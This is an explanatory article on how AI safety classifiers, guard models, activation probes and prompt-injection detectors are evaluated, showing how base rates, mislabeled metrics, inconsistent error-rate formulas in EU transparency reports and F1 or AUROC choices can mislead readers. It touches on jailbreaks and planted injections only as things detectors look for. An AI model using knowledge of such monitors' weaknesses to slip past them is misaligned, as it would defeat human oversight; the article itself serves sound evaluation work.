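# Misdefined metrics and reporting errors in published results on AI safety classifiers

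## How a safety classifier's result is produced

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether a piece of content is harmful. The content can be a social media post, an image, a question to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answer. The verdict usually leads to an action, such as taking down the post, refusing the chatbot request, or sending the item to a human reviewer. Developers publish figures on how well their classifiers work, and companies choose between classifiers partly on those figures. Producing a published figure takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can leave readers with a very wrong idea of how the classifier will perform for them.

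### What safety classifiers do

Platforms ran classifiers on users' posts long before chatbots were common. General-purpose language models now do some of that work. In July 2026, Hu's *Safety-Flag* gave six such models the single task of reading an item and deciding whether to flag it.

A guard model is usually a small language model that reads a chatbot user's prompt, and often the chatbot's answer too, and returns "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with a category of harm. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such defences, sorts them by whether they act before the prompt reaches the chatbot, during the chatbot's computation, or after it has answered. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023, and Google (ShieldGemma), IBM (Granite Guardian), Alibaba (Qwen Guard) and OpenAI (GPT-OSS Safeguard) have since released their own guards. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*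 (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares fourteen models with between 110 million and 20 billion parameters, and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares thirty-five.

These guards do not share a definition of harm. Their lists of hazards differ so much that *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) rules out comparing several of them directly on its own scheme. Guards also perform better on some kinds of text than on others. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) points out that a refusal and a harmful answer can follow the same prompt and need opposite labels. A guard that only recognises harmful topics will therefore fail on answers. Many chatbots now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the guard a third kind of text to classify. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eighteen guards on all three kinds and found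 average F1 scores (a combined measure, defined below) of 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final answers and 66.3% on reasoning.

Prompt-attack detectors look for text written to take control of a model. The text may be a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a chatbot's safety training. It may also be a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in an e-mail or web page for an AI agent to read during a task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen of these detectors on the outputs of agents' tools. One detector, PIGuard, gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score, 1.00.

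Probes read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, rather than the text itself. Since the model computes these anyway, a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes achieve accuracy comparable to that of language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini against requests for help with cyberattacks.

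### From a labelled example to a published figure

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that their probe detects 93.1% of harmful test material.

The first step is to label the test set, which holds 6,282 conversations between users and AI agents. A language model split each conversation into chunks (a request, an action, an explanation) and answered a fixed set of policy questions about every chunk. Chunks with conflicting answers were left unlabelled and excluded from the evaluation, so the 93.1% covers only chunks that the model could label. That left 25,004 harmful and 91,585 benign chunks.

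The probe then produces a number between 0 and 1 after every token (a word or part of a word), and the highest number in a chunk is that chunk's score.

Content counts as harmful if its score is above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed harm. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold so that it would flag at most 5% of the benign conversations in a separate group, the validation set. Some guards give only a label, not a score, but somebody has still decided what counts as harmful. Qwen Guard, for instance, labels content safe, unsafe or controversial. When Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, the guard caught 84.0% of the harmful items and ranked first of fourteen. Had they counted it as safe, the guard would have caught 46.8% and ranked tenth.

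Researchers then count how often the probe's decisions match the labels. The probe matched the label on 93.1% of the 25,004 harmful chunks, so it caught roughly 23,300 and missed about 1,700. The paper compares this with 72.7% for a baseline, the method a new one is measured against. Here the baseline is Kimi K3, a general language model that reads the text.

The paper also reports a false alarm rate of 5.44%, but this is a share of whole benign conversations (about 188 of 3,454), while the 93.1% is a share of chunks. Alfano and colleagues have a good reason to count false alarms by conversation, since a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session. But readers can't combine the two figures to work out how many of the probe's flags are correct. The choice of unit can also change a false alarm rate a great deal. In Liu's test, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs on one benchmark,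 but 59.8% of the tasks had at least one false flag because a task usually involves several outputs.

A published rate describes a classifier, a threshold and a test set together, so changing the data also changes the figures. With the same thresholds, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions, but 5.73% of the benign requests in a set of single cybersecurity requests. It caught only 78.7% of the harmful requests in that set.

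### The confusion matrix and the metrics

Suppose that 100,000 messages pass through a classifier and 1% of them are harmful. The classifier flags 90% of the harmful messages and 1% of the benign ones. Four counts describe everything it did, and together they make up the confusion matrix, in which "positive" means harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
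| Benign | 990 false positives (FP) | 98,010 true negatives (TN) | 99,000 |

Most metrics in published tables are ratios of these counts. The last column below gives the results for the same classifier on a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign messages. It still flags 90% of the harmful messages and 1% of the benign ones, which gives 900 true positives and only 10 false positives.

| Metric | Formula | 1% harmful | 50% harmful |
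|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of all items that are harmful | (TP + FN) / all | 1% | 50% |
| Recall: share of harmful items that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate: share of benign items that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% | 1% |
| Precision: share of flagged items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 47.6% | 98.9% |
| False discovery rate: share of flagged items that are benign | FP / (TP + FP) = 1 − precision | 52.4% | 1.1% |
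| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 62.3% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy: share of all items that it gets right | (TP + TN) / all | 98.9% | 94.5% |

Accuracy is the least useful of these when harm is rare. A program that flags nothing would get 99,000 of the 100,000 messages right, and its 99% accuracy would be higher than that of the classifier that catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Even on balanced data, accuracy doesn't show whether a classifier mostly flags benign items or misses harmful ones. In Hu's test, a model with 54% accuracy flagged 85% of benign items, while another with 68% accuracy missed 54% of harmful ones.

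F1 ignores the true negatives altogether, which spares it accuracy's problem. It still depends on the base rate, because precision does. (It also comes in several variants.)

Two further metrics do without a single threshold. Slide the threshold from one end to the other, plot recall against the false positive rate at each stop, and the area under the curve is the AUROC. Plot precision against recall and the area is the AUPRC:

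$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{recall}\; d(\text{false positive rate}), \qquad \text{AUPRC} = \int_0^1 \text{precision}\; d(\text{recall})$$

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so random scores give an AUROC of 0.5. They give an AUPRC equal to the base rate. Both metrics measure how well the scores rank the items. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes ranking quality from the quality of a deployed detector's decisions under a limit on false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) likewise concludes that, for detectors that read a model's internals, AUROC does not indicate how much protection they provide at the low false positive rates that systems with real users need.

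Jailbreak tests measure the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. A judge, usually another language model, reads the chatbot's answer and decides whether it is harmful. Wang and colleagues count an attack on a chatbot protected by a classifier as successful only if it gets past both the classifier and the chatbot's own training, so the attack success rate differs from the classifier's miss rate. If the 1,000 harmful messages in the example are all attacks and the classifier lets 100 through, its miss rate is 10%. If the chatbot then refuses 60 of those 100, the attack success rate falls to 4% because of the chatbot's refusals, not the classifier.

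### Why precision collapses when harm is rare

The two right-hand columns of the metrics table describe one classifier. Its precision falls from 98.9% to 47.6% only because there are now 99 benign messages for every harmful one, and 1% of a very large number is still a lot. Writing $\pi$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

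If one message in a thousand is harmful, precision drops to 8.3%. Raising precision to 90% at a base rate of 1%, with recall unchanged, would require cutting the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

Test sets for safety classifiers have much higher base rates than these. In Wu and colleagues' test set, 57% of the prompts are unsafe. The best guard on those prompts, PolyGuard-8B, has an F1 of 91.2%; it misses 9.6% of the unsafe prompts and flags 9.1% of the safe ones. With the same two rates on traffic that is 1% harmful, its precision would be about 9%, or ten false alarms for every correct flag. The rates would also change on real traffic, and a person choosing a guard cannot tell from the F1 whether they would rise or fall.

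Harsh and colleagues' data show the effect of the answer key alone. Most of their 79,331 items carry a toxicity score from an automated rater, and they tried several cut-offs for calling an item unsafe. At a cut-off of 0.3, 90.6% of the whole collection counts as unsafe and Qwen Guard's precision is 96.5%. At 0.7 the unsafe share is 24.4% and precision is 33.8%. By arithmetic from the published figures, the guard flagged about 53,000 items both times. Its behaviour stayed the same while the labels changed underneath it. (Recall went the other way, from 71.2% to 92.3%, presumably because the items still labelled unsafe were the more blatant ones.)

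Attacks are rare in live traffic, and developers who run classifiers on it plan for this. When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues therefore give false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks.

### Three things that people call an error

A reported number can be wrong, correct but mislabeled, or correct and properly labeled but insufficient to support the claim based on it. Recalculation catches a wrong number but can make an unsupported claim look confirmed, so it is useful to distinguish these errors. Harsh and colleagues' comparison contains one of each.

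The published precision figures are inconsistent. For Nemotron Safety, NVIDIA's guard, the printed confusion matrix has 42.3% of all items as true positives and 17.6% as false positives, which gives a precision of 42.3 / 59.9, or 70.6%. The main results table lists 74.9%. The matrices and the table disagree on precision for thirteen of the fourteen models. The gap is largest for MetaHateBERT, at 42.6% from the matrix and 65.4% in the table. The matrices are more likely to be wrong, because Nemotron's recall, precision and accuracy in the table are consistent with one another.

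An appendix column headed "ROC-AUC" is mislabeled. Its entries equal the average of recall and one minus the false positive rate, which is called balanced accuracy. The heading is partly defensible, since *Metrics and scoring*, a reference page for the Python library scikit-learn, notes that balanced accuracy is also the area under the curve when computed from yes/no verdicts instead of scores. But most readers will take "ROC-AUC" to mean a measure of ranking across all thresholds. The classifier in the worked example has a balanced accuracy of 94.5%, but its real AUROC could be anywhere from 89.1% to 99.9%, and the confusion matrix cannot narrow that range.

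Harsh and colleagues do not support their claim that Qwen Guard is the best performer. They rank the models by recall, on which Qwen Guard scores 84.0%, and offer the results as guidance for choosing a guard in production. The 84.0% is correct, but Qwen Guard also flags 46% of the safe items, and a program that flagged everything would rank first with a recall of 100%. Harsh and colleagues argue that missing harmful content is worse than blocking harmless content. That view is defensible in some settings, but it does not make recall sufficient by itself. At Qwen Guard's false positive rate, about 45,500 of the 99,000 benign messages in the worked example would be blocked or sent to a reviewer.

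Qwen Guard would probably flag fewer than 46% of ordinary messages. All of the safe items in the benchmark come from a single collection, and about four-fifths of them have toxicity scores between 0.3 and 0.5, just under the cut-off. The benchmark cannot show how much lower the rate would be for ordinary messages, which a company would need to know when deciding whether to install the guard.

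## Error rates that share a name but not a formula

Companies that run safety classifiers on live traffic also publish error rates, and European Union law requires some of them to. A temporary 2021 regulation let e-mail and messaging services scan for child sexual abuse if they reported the scanning's error rates each year. The Digital Services Act, a broader law on online platforms, requires accuracy figures for automated moderation. Companies have largely chosen their own formulas under both laws.

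### Five companies and three formulas

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects the scanning figures of Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo for 2023 and 2024. One table gives an "error ratio" for each company. For 2023, the ratio is 1.14% at Google, 0.32% at Meta, 0% at LinkedIn and 20% at Yubo.

Google's reviewers did not confirm 18 of the 1,576 items its software flagged as abuse material. That is a false discovery rate of 1.14%, assuming the reviewers were right. The rate covers only hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of each file and compares it with those of known abuse material. Google also uses AI classifiers to find new material, but the table has no rate for them.

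Yubo calculates its rate in nearly the same way, as the share of cases flagged as grooming (winning a child's trust to abuse the child) in which moderators took no action. Its 20% rate covers only grooming and new images. Both are much harder to recognise than a copy of a known file, so the gap between Google's and Yubo's rates is probably due more to the task than to the quality of the software.

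Meta counts an error only when a user appeals and Meta restores the item. It restored about 11,600 of the 3.6 million items it had acted on, an error rate of 0.32%. LinkedIn instead divides reversals by appeals. It received no appeals in 2023, so its ratio is 0:0, which is undefined, but the table lists it as 0%. The 2024 entry is also 0:0, but a different table in the same document lists one complaint to LinkedIn that year. Microsoft gave no rate because it considered its data insufficient. It had reversed decisions on 34 items without receiving any appeals.

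The document also lists appeals and their outcomes, which is enough to try one company's formula on another company's numbers:

| Company and year | Printed "error ratio" | Unconfirmed flags ÷ all flags | Reversals ÷ items or accounts acted on | Reversals ÷ appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google 2023 | 1.14% | 1.14% | – | 3.4% |
| Google 2024 | 0.54% | 0.54% | – | 8.8% |
| LinkedIn 2023 | 0% | – | 0% (0 of 2) | undefined |
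| Meta 2023 | 0.32% | – | 0.32% | 4.6% |
| Meta 2024 | 0.12% | – | 0.12% | 2.3% |
| Yubo 2023 | 20% | 20% | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Yubo 2024 | 13% | 13% | 0% | 0% |

Meta's 0.32% error rate becomes 4.6% under LinkedIn's formula (11,600 of about 254,500 appealed items), and Yubo's 20% becomes 0.6% under Meta's. The choice of formula can also determine whether a rate rises or falls. Google's error ratio halved between 2023 and 2024 by its own formula but more than doubled by LinkedIn's, from 10 successful appeals out of 297 to 19 out of 216.

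Something similar happened at Meta a year earlier. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), the predecessor of the 2025 document, reported that in 2022 Meta restored 12.8% of the items that users appealed and 0.06% of the items it had acted on. In 2023 the first rate fell to 4.6%, while the second rose more than fivefold. They moved in opposite directions because users appealed about 0.4% of Meta's actions in 2022 and about 7% in 2023. Readers can't tell from either rate whether the scanning got better or worse.

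The 2023 document also warned that the companies' approach might not match what statisticians mean by false positives. In 2025 the European Commission described its table as covering only the accuracy of the technologies themselves. That description is wrong for Meta and LinkedIn, because the numerators of their error rates depend on which users complain and how staff respond.

The European Commission concludes that reviewers overwhelmingly confirm the material that software flags. Only Google and Yubo supplied figures on confirmations, and Google's cover 3,410 flags over two years. More than 99% of the reported cases came from Meta, but the table has no confirmation rate for Meta. Meta's reviewers audit hash matches, so the company could presumably publish a figure using Google's formula.

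### False positive rate and false discovery rate

None of these ratios is a false positive rate. Calculating one would require a count of all the benign items scanned, and most of the companies did not report how much they scanned.

LinkedIn's figures for the second half of 2021 show how far apart two error rates can be. The company processed 8 million images and videos from the EU. Its staff reviewed 75 files as potential abuse material and confirmed 31. If software flagged all 75, the false discovery rate was 44 out of 75, or 59%, and the false positive rate was 44 in 8 million, or about 0.0006%. The European Commission reported an error rate of 0% because no user appealed. The owners of those 44 files probably had nothing to appeal, since reviewers had dismissed the flags.

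Both of the Commission's documents confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate. They state that Thorn, a non-profit that builds detection software, can set its classifier to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". But 99% precision means a false discovery rate of 1%. The Commission's two figures can both be true, by the precision formula given earlier, only if at least 9% of the scanned files are abuse material, which may well have been the case in Thorn's test set.

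Live traffic is not. Microsoft identified about 26,000 items of abuse material among the 9.6 billion it processed worldwide in 2024, or 0.00027%. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would have flagged 9.6 million harmless files in that traffic, about 370 for each of the 26,000. Keeping precision at 99% would take a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 37 million. (The true base rate is higher than 0.00027%, because the 26,000 are only what Microsoft found, but it would have to be tens of thousands of times higher to rescue the claim.)

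The documents also quote a false positive rate of at most 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching tool. At that rate, all the files Microsoft processed in 2023 and 2024 would be expected to produce less than one false flag. Google's reviewers rejected 18 hash matches in a single year, out of a far smaller number of flags. These figures may be consistent, because the 1 in 50 billion presumably counts accidental matches between unrelated pictures, whereas a reviewer may also reject a perfect match because the original file did not belong on the list. Possible causes of this kind, according to the European Commission, are the lack of a common list of material confirmed as illegal in the EU and differences between EU and US legal definitions.

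"Accuracy" is also used inconsistently. The European Commission reports an accuracy of 87% for Yubo's grooming detection, but this figure is precision, since it means that moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 flags. The Commission's next sentence cites research in which machine learning methods reached 92% accuracy in the usual sense, so the two percentages measure different quantities.

None of these error rates measures recall. LinkedIn found two abusive images among more than 24 million in 2023, and its error ratio would have been 0% even if its software had missed two thousand others.

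### What the German police figure measures

In 2024, 48% of the reports of suspected abuse that Germany received from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) were not relevant under German criminal law, a figure that looks far worse than anything in the Commission's table. NCMEC receives reports from US platforms and passes them on to the countries concerned. According to *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025), a press release that the Bundesministerium des Innern issued with the federal police, the Bundeskriminalamt, Germany received 205,728 such reports, of which 106,353 were relevant, leaving 99,375 that were not. The share that were not relevant was slightly higher in 2023, when Germany received 180,287 reports and 89,336 were relevant, according to a parliamentary paper, Bundestag (2025).

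The 48% resembles a false discovery rate for the whole chain from platform to police. The police count reports, which can each contain several files, and judge them by German criminal law, while Google's reviewers decide whether an individual item is abuse material. The reports also come from a much wider group of services than the five in the Commission's table. In 2024, chat, messaging and e-mail services accounted for only 36% of NCMEC's reports about the EU. The German figure is therefore compatible with Google's 1.14%.

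The ministry gives no reasons for the 99,375. The European Commission lists some general reasons why reports across the EU do not become investigations. A report may contain too little information, police may merge several reports about one suspect, or the material may show exploitation without being criminal under national law. A report with too little information can still show real abuse, so counting investigations makes the software look even worse. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, Holger Münch, president of the Bundeskriminalamt, said his office forwarded cases from the 2024 reports to state authorities about 16,000 times. Dividing that by 205,728 gives about 8%, which would suggest an "error rate" of 92%, though nobody has shown that the other reports were mistakes.

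The police figure is a good measure of workload. It shows that officers had to read almost two reports for each one relevant to German criminal law.

### Appeals as a measure of accuracy

Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but does not define accuracy. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, finds that the wording permits at least three approaches. A platform can report the share of decisions that it did not overturn after a complaint, estimate precision by having people re-review a sample of removals, or describe its accuracy in words.

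A study by Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn found that platforms use labels such as "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate" for measures that are not equivalent. A reader can guess that the numerator of an overturn rate is the number of reversals, but the label "specific accuracy" doesn't indicate what is being counted.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts and is wrong about 100,000 of them, so its precision is 90%. If one in twenty of the wronged users appeals and wins, the platform reverses 5,000 removals, and its accuracy measured by complaint outcomes is 99.5%. If it then makes appealing harder and successful appeals fall by half, that accuracy rises to 99.75%, even though the software makes the same mistakes.

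Platforms have understandable reasons to use appeals anyway. Agarwal and colleagues put the cost at close to zero because the records already exist, whereas re-reviewing samples costs money every time and works poorly for small markets or rare kinds of violation. A reversal is also the company's own admission of a mistake, so the company doesn't need to argue with an outside reviewer about the rules. Facebook raised a different difficulty after experts it had commissioned asked it in 2019 to publish precision and recall. According to Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, the company replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used them internally.

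The experts wanted Facebook to publish reversal rates, but wrote that "they should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy". Davy, a former data scientist in the trust and safety team at the design company Canva, gives an example of how little can be learned from appeals. In late 2024 Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled. Meta was probably removing more innocent posts than before, but appeals can't show how many more, because they leave out the people who never appealed, and willingness to appeal varies a lot between groups.

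Platforms also uphold some wrong decisions when users appeal. Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body, and in the first half of 2025 these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. The 52% does not apply to rejected appeals in general, because these users chose to pursue their cases further.

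Agarwal and colleagues accept that appeals cannot estimate the number of errors and propose to use them as a minimum instead. If $R$ is the number of reversed removals, $\varepsilon$ the largest plausible share of reversals that did not correct a real mistake (a goodwill gesture, say), and $F$ the number of wrongful removals, then

$$F \ge (1-\varepsilon)R$$

It doesn't matter who appeals, because errors that nobody contests can only make $F$ larger. In the paper's example, a platform that promised at most 3% wrongful removals reverses 47,000 of a million removals, or 4.7%. The platform has broken its promise unless more than 36% of those reversals were not real corrections. This conclusion requires that the reversals come from the same million removals and that the second reviewer applied the same rules to the same evidence.

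If the 11,600 restorations corrected real mistakes among the 3.6 million items, Meta's 0.32% is a lower bound on its error rate. The published numbers don't give a useful upper bound, because users left about 93% of the actions unchallenged.

The method needs a target to test, and the Digital Services Act does not require platforms to announce one in advance. It also fails if the platform defines accuracy by complaint outcomes, because reversals would then be used to check a measure that is itself based on reversals.

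### Recall for removed content

In 2024 the Commission adopted a common template for these transparency reports, Implementing Regulation 2024/2835. It asks for "the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", together with the method behind them. This improves on a request for accuracy alone. Taken literally, though, it covers only removed content, where recall is always 100% and accuracy equals precision, so two of the three metrics add no information.

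A platform can estimate precision by re-reviewing a sample of removals. But false negatives and true negatives are posts that stayed up, so in a set of removed posts both are zero:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+0} = 100\%, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+0}{TP+FP+0+0} = \text{precision}$$

If recall were calculated only from removed posts, any classifier that removed at least one violating post would have perfect recall, however many it missed. To measure recall, the platform has to look for violations among the posts it left up. That takes a lot of reviewing, because if one in a thousand of those posts breaks the rules, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about ten violations.

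A cheaper option is to count the missed violations that users reported later. Agarwal and colleagues show that this gives a maximum for recall. If a platform removes a million posts automatically and later confirms 140,000 user reports about posts it had missed, recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. The true figure is lower if some of the removals were wrong or some violations went unreported, so a platform that published 87.7% as its recall would be assuming that neither had happened.

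### The first reports on the common template

The first basic transparency reports on the new template, for the second half of 2025, include precision and recall, which Davy had expected them to leave out. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. Most are close to perfect, but a few recall values are strikingly low.

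The three metrics together also reveal something about the data behind them. With $\pi$ for the share of violating items, $r$ for recall and $p$ for precision, missed violations make up $\pi(1-r)$ of all items and false flags make up $\pi r(1-p)/p$. Added together, they must equal one minus accuracy, so

$$\pi = \frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{1-2r+r/p}$$

The last column below applies this formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected, allowing for rounding where it matters.

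| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 10% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 75% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
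| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145% (impossible) |

If each platform's three figures come from one confusion matrix, TikTok measured accuracy on data that was almost all violations, while Facebook's data contained very few. In that case, the accuracy figures, 91.8% for TikTok and 100% for Facebook, don't show that Facebook's classifier is better. Facebook missed 48% of violations, but its accuracy still rounds to 100% because violations were so rare.

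YouTube's accuracy on user content is what a program that removed nothing would get. Its recall of 0.0015 means it caught 15 of every 10,000 violating items, compared with 9,996 of every 10,000 in its ads. Because of this contrast, Trujillo and colleagues question whether the metrics are comparable. YouTube's moderation seems unlikely to be that bad. Perhaps YouTube credited the software only with removals in which no human took part, and counted everything else as a miss.

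Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, which cannot all describe the same set of decisions. With that precision and recall, accuracy must be at least about 89%, even allowing for rounding. Snapchat may have averaged each metric separately over several countries or systems, which can produce combinations that no single confusion matrix allows.

The platforms also differ on what counts as automatic. Besides publishing summary reports, they must record each moderation decision in a public database run by the EU. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two. Facebook and Instagram report extensive automated moderation in their summaries, but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions in the database as involving no automation, even though it made them almost instantly. The comparison cannot establish which record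 is right, and some of the differences may arise because platforms interpret the same rule differently. Pinterest's summary lists a very high share of its moderation as fully automated, while its database entries list 99% of decisions as partly automated. Pinterest's 96% precision could therefore apply to most of the 184 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative, or to hardly any of them.

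## F1 and area-under-the-curve scores

Researchers who test a classifier on labelled data can count its misses, which platforms mostly can't do on live traffic. They usually rank classifiers by a single number, most often F1, AUPRC or AUROC. A classifier can get a respectable F1 without telling harmful from harmless content at all, and a high AUROC while missing most attacks at the thresholds companies need. AUPRC and the version of F1 that averages over classes also have several accepted formulas, so two correct programs can give different values for the same predictions.

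### The F1 of flagging everything

A program that flags every item has a recall of 100%, and its precision equals the base rate $\pi$. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \pi \cdot 1}{\pi + 1} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

A classifier that labels every input harmful has an F1 score of 0.02 on traffic that is 1% harmful, which is obviously poor. On a balanced test set its score is 0.67, which looks like the score of a mediocre but working classifier.

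Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that a classifier with no information maximizes its expected F1 by flagging everything. If it flags a random share $q$ of the items, its precision is $\pi$, the share of items that are positive, and its recall is $q$. Its expected F1 is therefore about $2\pi q/(\pi+q)$, which rises until $q$ reaches 1.

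They also show that when scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best achievable F1. Whether to flag a message then depends on the other messages in the batch, which a company has no obvious reason to want. A message with a 10% chance of being harmful is flagged if it is the riskiest in the batch. If all the others have a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same message is not flagged.

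### The R-Judge audit

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) collected 569 records of AI agents at work and asked eleven language models whether each agent had acted safely. It ranked the models by F1 and included the score for a coin flip, 51.32%, as a comparison. GPT-4o came first with 74.45%, and three other models also scored higher than the coin flip. But 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" would have scored 69.0%, and only GPT-4o scored higher than that.

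The audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) repeated the test on newer models, using the current release of R-Judge, in which 301 of 571 records are unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690 on this release. Of the 21 models with valid results, five scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although according to the audit all five do discriminate between safe and unsafe records.

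Balanced accuracy, by contrast, is the average of recall and the share of safe records that the model passes, so any constant answer gets 0.5 whatever the base rate. Three of the five low scorers, Mistral-Nemo, GPT-4.1-nano and Claude 3 Haiku, have balanced accuracies of 0.63, 0.59 and 0.51, calculated from the audit's table. Claude 3 Haiku's 0.51 is too close to 0.5 to show much on 571 records. Mistral-Nemo and GPT-4.1-nano are clearly better than a constant answer, yet their F1 scores are lower than that of a constant answer.

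Two models can also have similar F1 scores but very different false positive rates. OpenAI's o3-mini wrongly flagged 3% of the safe records, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 96%. The F1 of o3-mini is 0.702, and the audit's other figures imply 0.69 or 0.70 for Llama. Balanced accuracy is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama.

The metric also affects conclusions about what makes a model good at the task. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, have a rank correlation of 0.76 with R-Judge F1 but only 0.16 with the share of safe records a model passes. Wang, Han and colleagues point out that this follows from the definitions, since F1 includes recall on unsafe records and the other measure doesn't.

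The original paper by Yuan and colleagues swaps its two coin-flip F1 scores, giving 56.34% for records with a planted attack and 49.14% for records without one. The recall and F1 figures printed for GPT-4o imply that 200 of the 414 attack records and 100 of the 155 others are unsafe, so the coin-flip scores should be 49.14% and 56.34% respectively. As a result, ChatGPT's F1 of 55.63% on the records without an attack looks better than chance in the table, when it is slightly below the correct coin-flip score. ChatGPT was still not guessing, since its balanced accuracy on those records is 62.8%.

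### Other test sets with many unsafe items

The same check works on any benchmark that publishes its base rate. The guard comparison by Harsh and colleagues, described earlier, is a good example because it used several cut-offs for calling an item unsafe. The table below adds the F1 score of a classifier that flags every item.

| Test set | Share unsafe | F1 of flagging everything | Classifiers with a lower F1 |
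|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, 571 records | 52.7% | 0.690 | 5 of 21 |
| Guard comparison, label cut-off 0.3 | 90.6% | 0.951 | 14 of 14 |
| Guard comparison, label cut-off 0.5 | 54.7% | 0.707 | 8 of 14 |
| Guard comparison, label cut-off 0.7 | 24.4% | 0.393 | 3 of 14 |

At the main cut-off of 0.5, eight of the fourteen guards have a lower F1 than a program that labels every item unsafe, and at 0.3 all fourteen do. Harsh and colleagues defend 0.5 partly by arguing that F1 peaks there for most models, but their table shows a peak at 0.5 for only three of the fourteen and at 0.4 for eight. Even if most models did peak at 0.5, that would be weak evidence for the cut-off, because lowering it makes more items count as unsafe, which raises F1 even for a program that always answers "unsafe".

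F1 reflects false alarms, since it rises when a false positive becomes a true negative, as long as the classifier has at least one true positive. The F1 score of a classifier with no skill isn't fixed, but readers can calculate it from the base rate.

Balanced accuracy has a fixed no-skill value, but it does not depend on the base rate, so it does not show how far precision falls when harm is rare.

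### Two formulas called macro-F1

F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. At a base rate of 1%, the classifier in the worked example has an F1 of 62.3% for the harmful class but 99.4% for the benign class. Many papers report macro-F1, which averages over the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under that name. They call them "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages". With $P_i$ and $R_i$ for the precision and recall of class $i$, $n$ for the number of classes, and $\bar P$ and $\bar R$ for the means over classes:

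$$\text{averaged F1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i+R_i}, \qquad \text{F1 of averages} = \frac{2\bar P \bar R}{\bar P+\bar R}$$

For the worked example they give 80.9% and 82.9%, close enough that few readers would notice. They can also be very far apart. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, published these results for a hate speech classifier tested on tweets by people whose tweets it had not seen in training:

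| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | 47.5 | 98.0 | 63.0 |
| Hateful | 75.3 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| Macro average | 61.4 | 50.8 | 34.9 |

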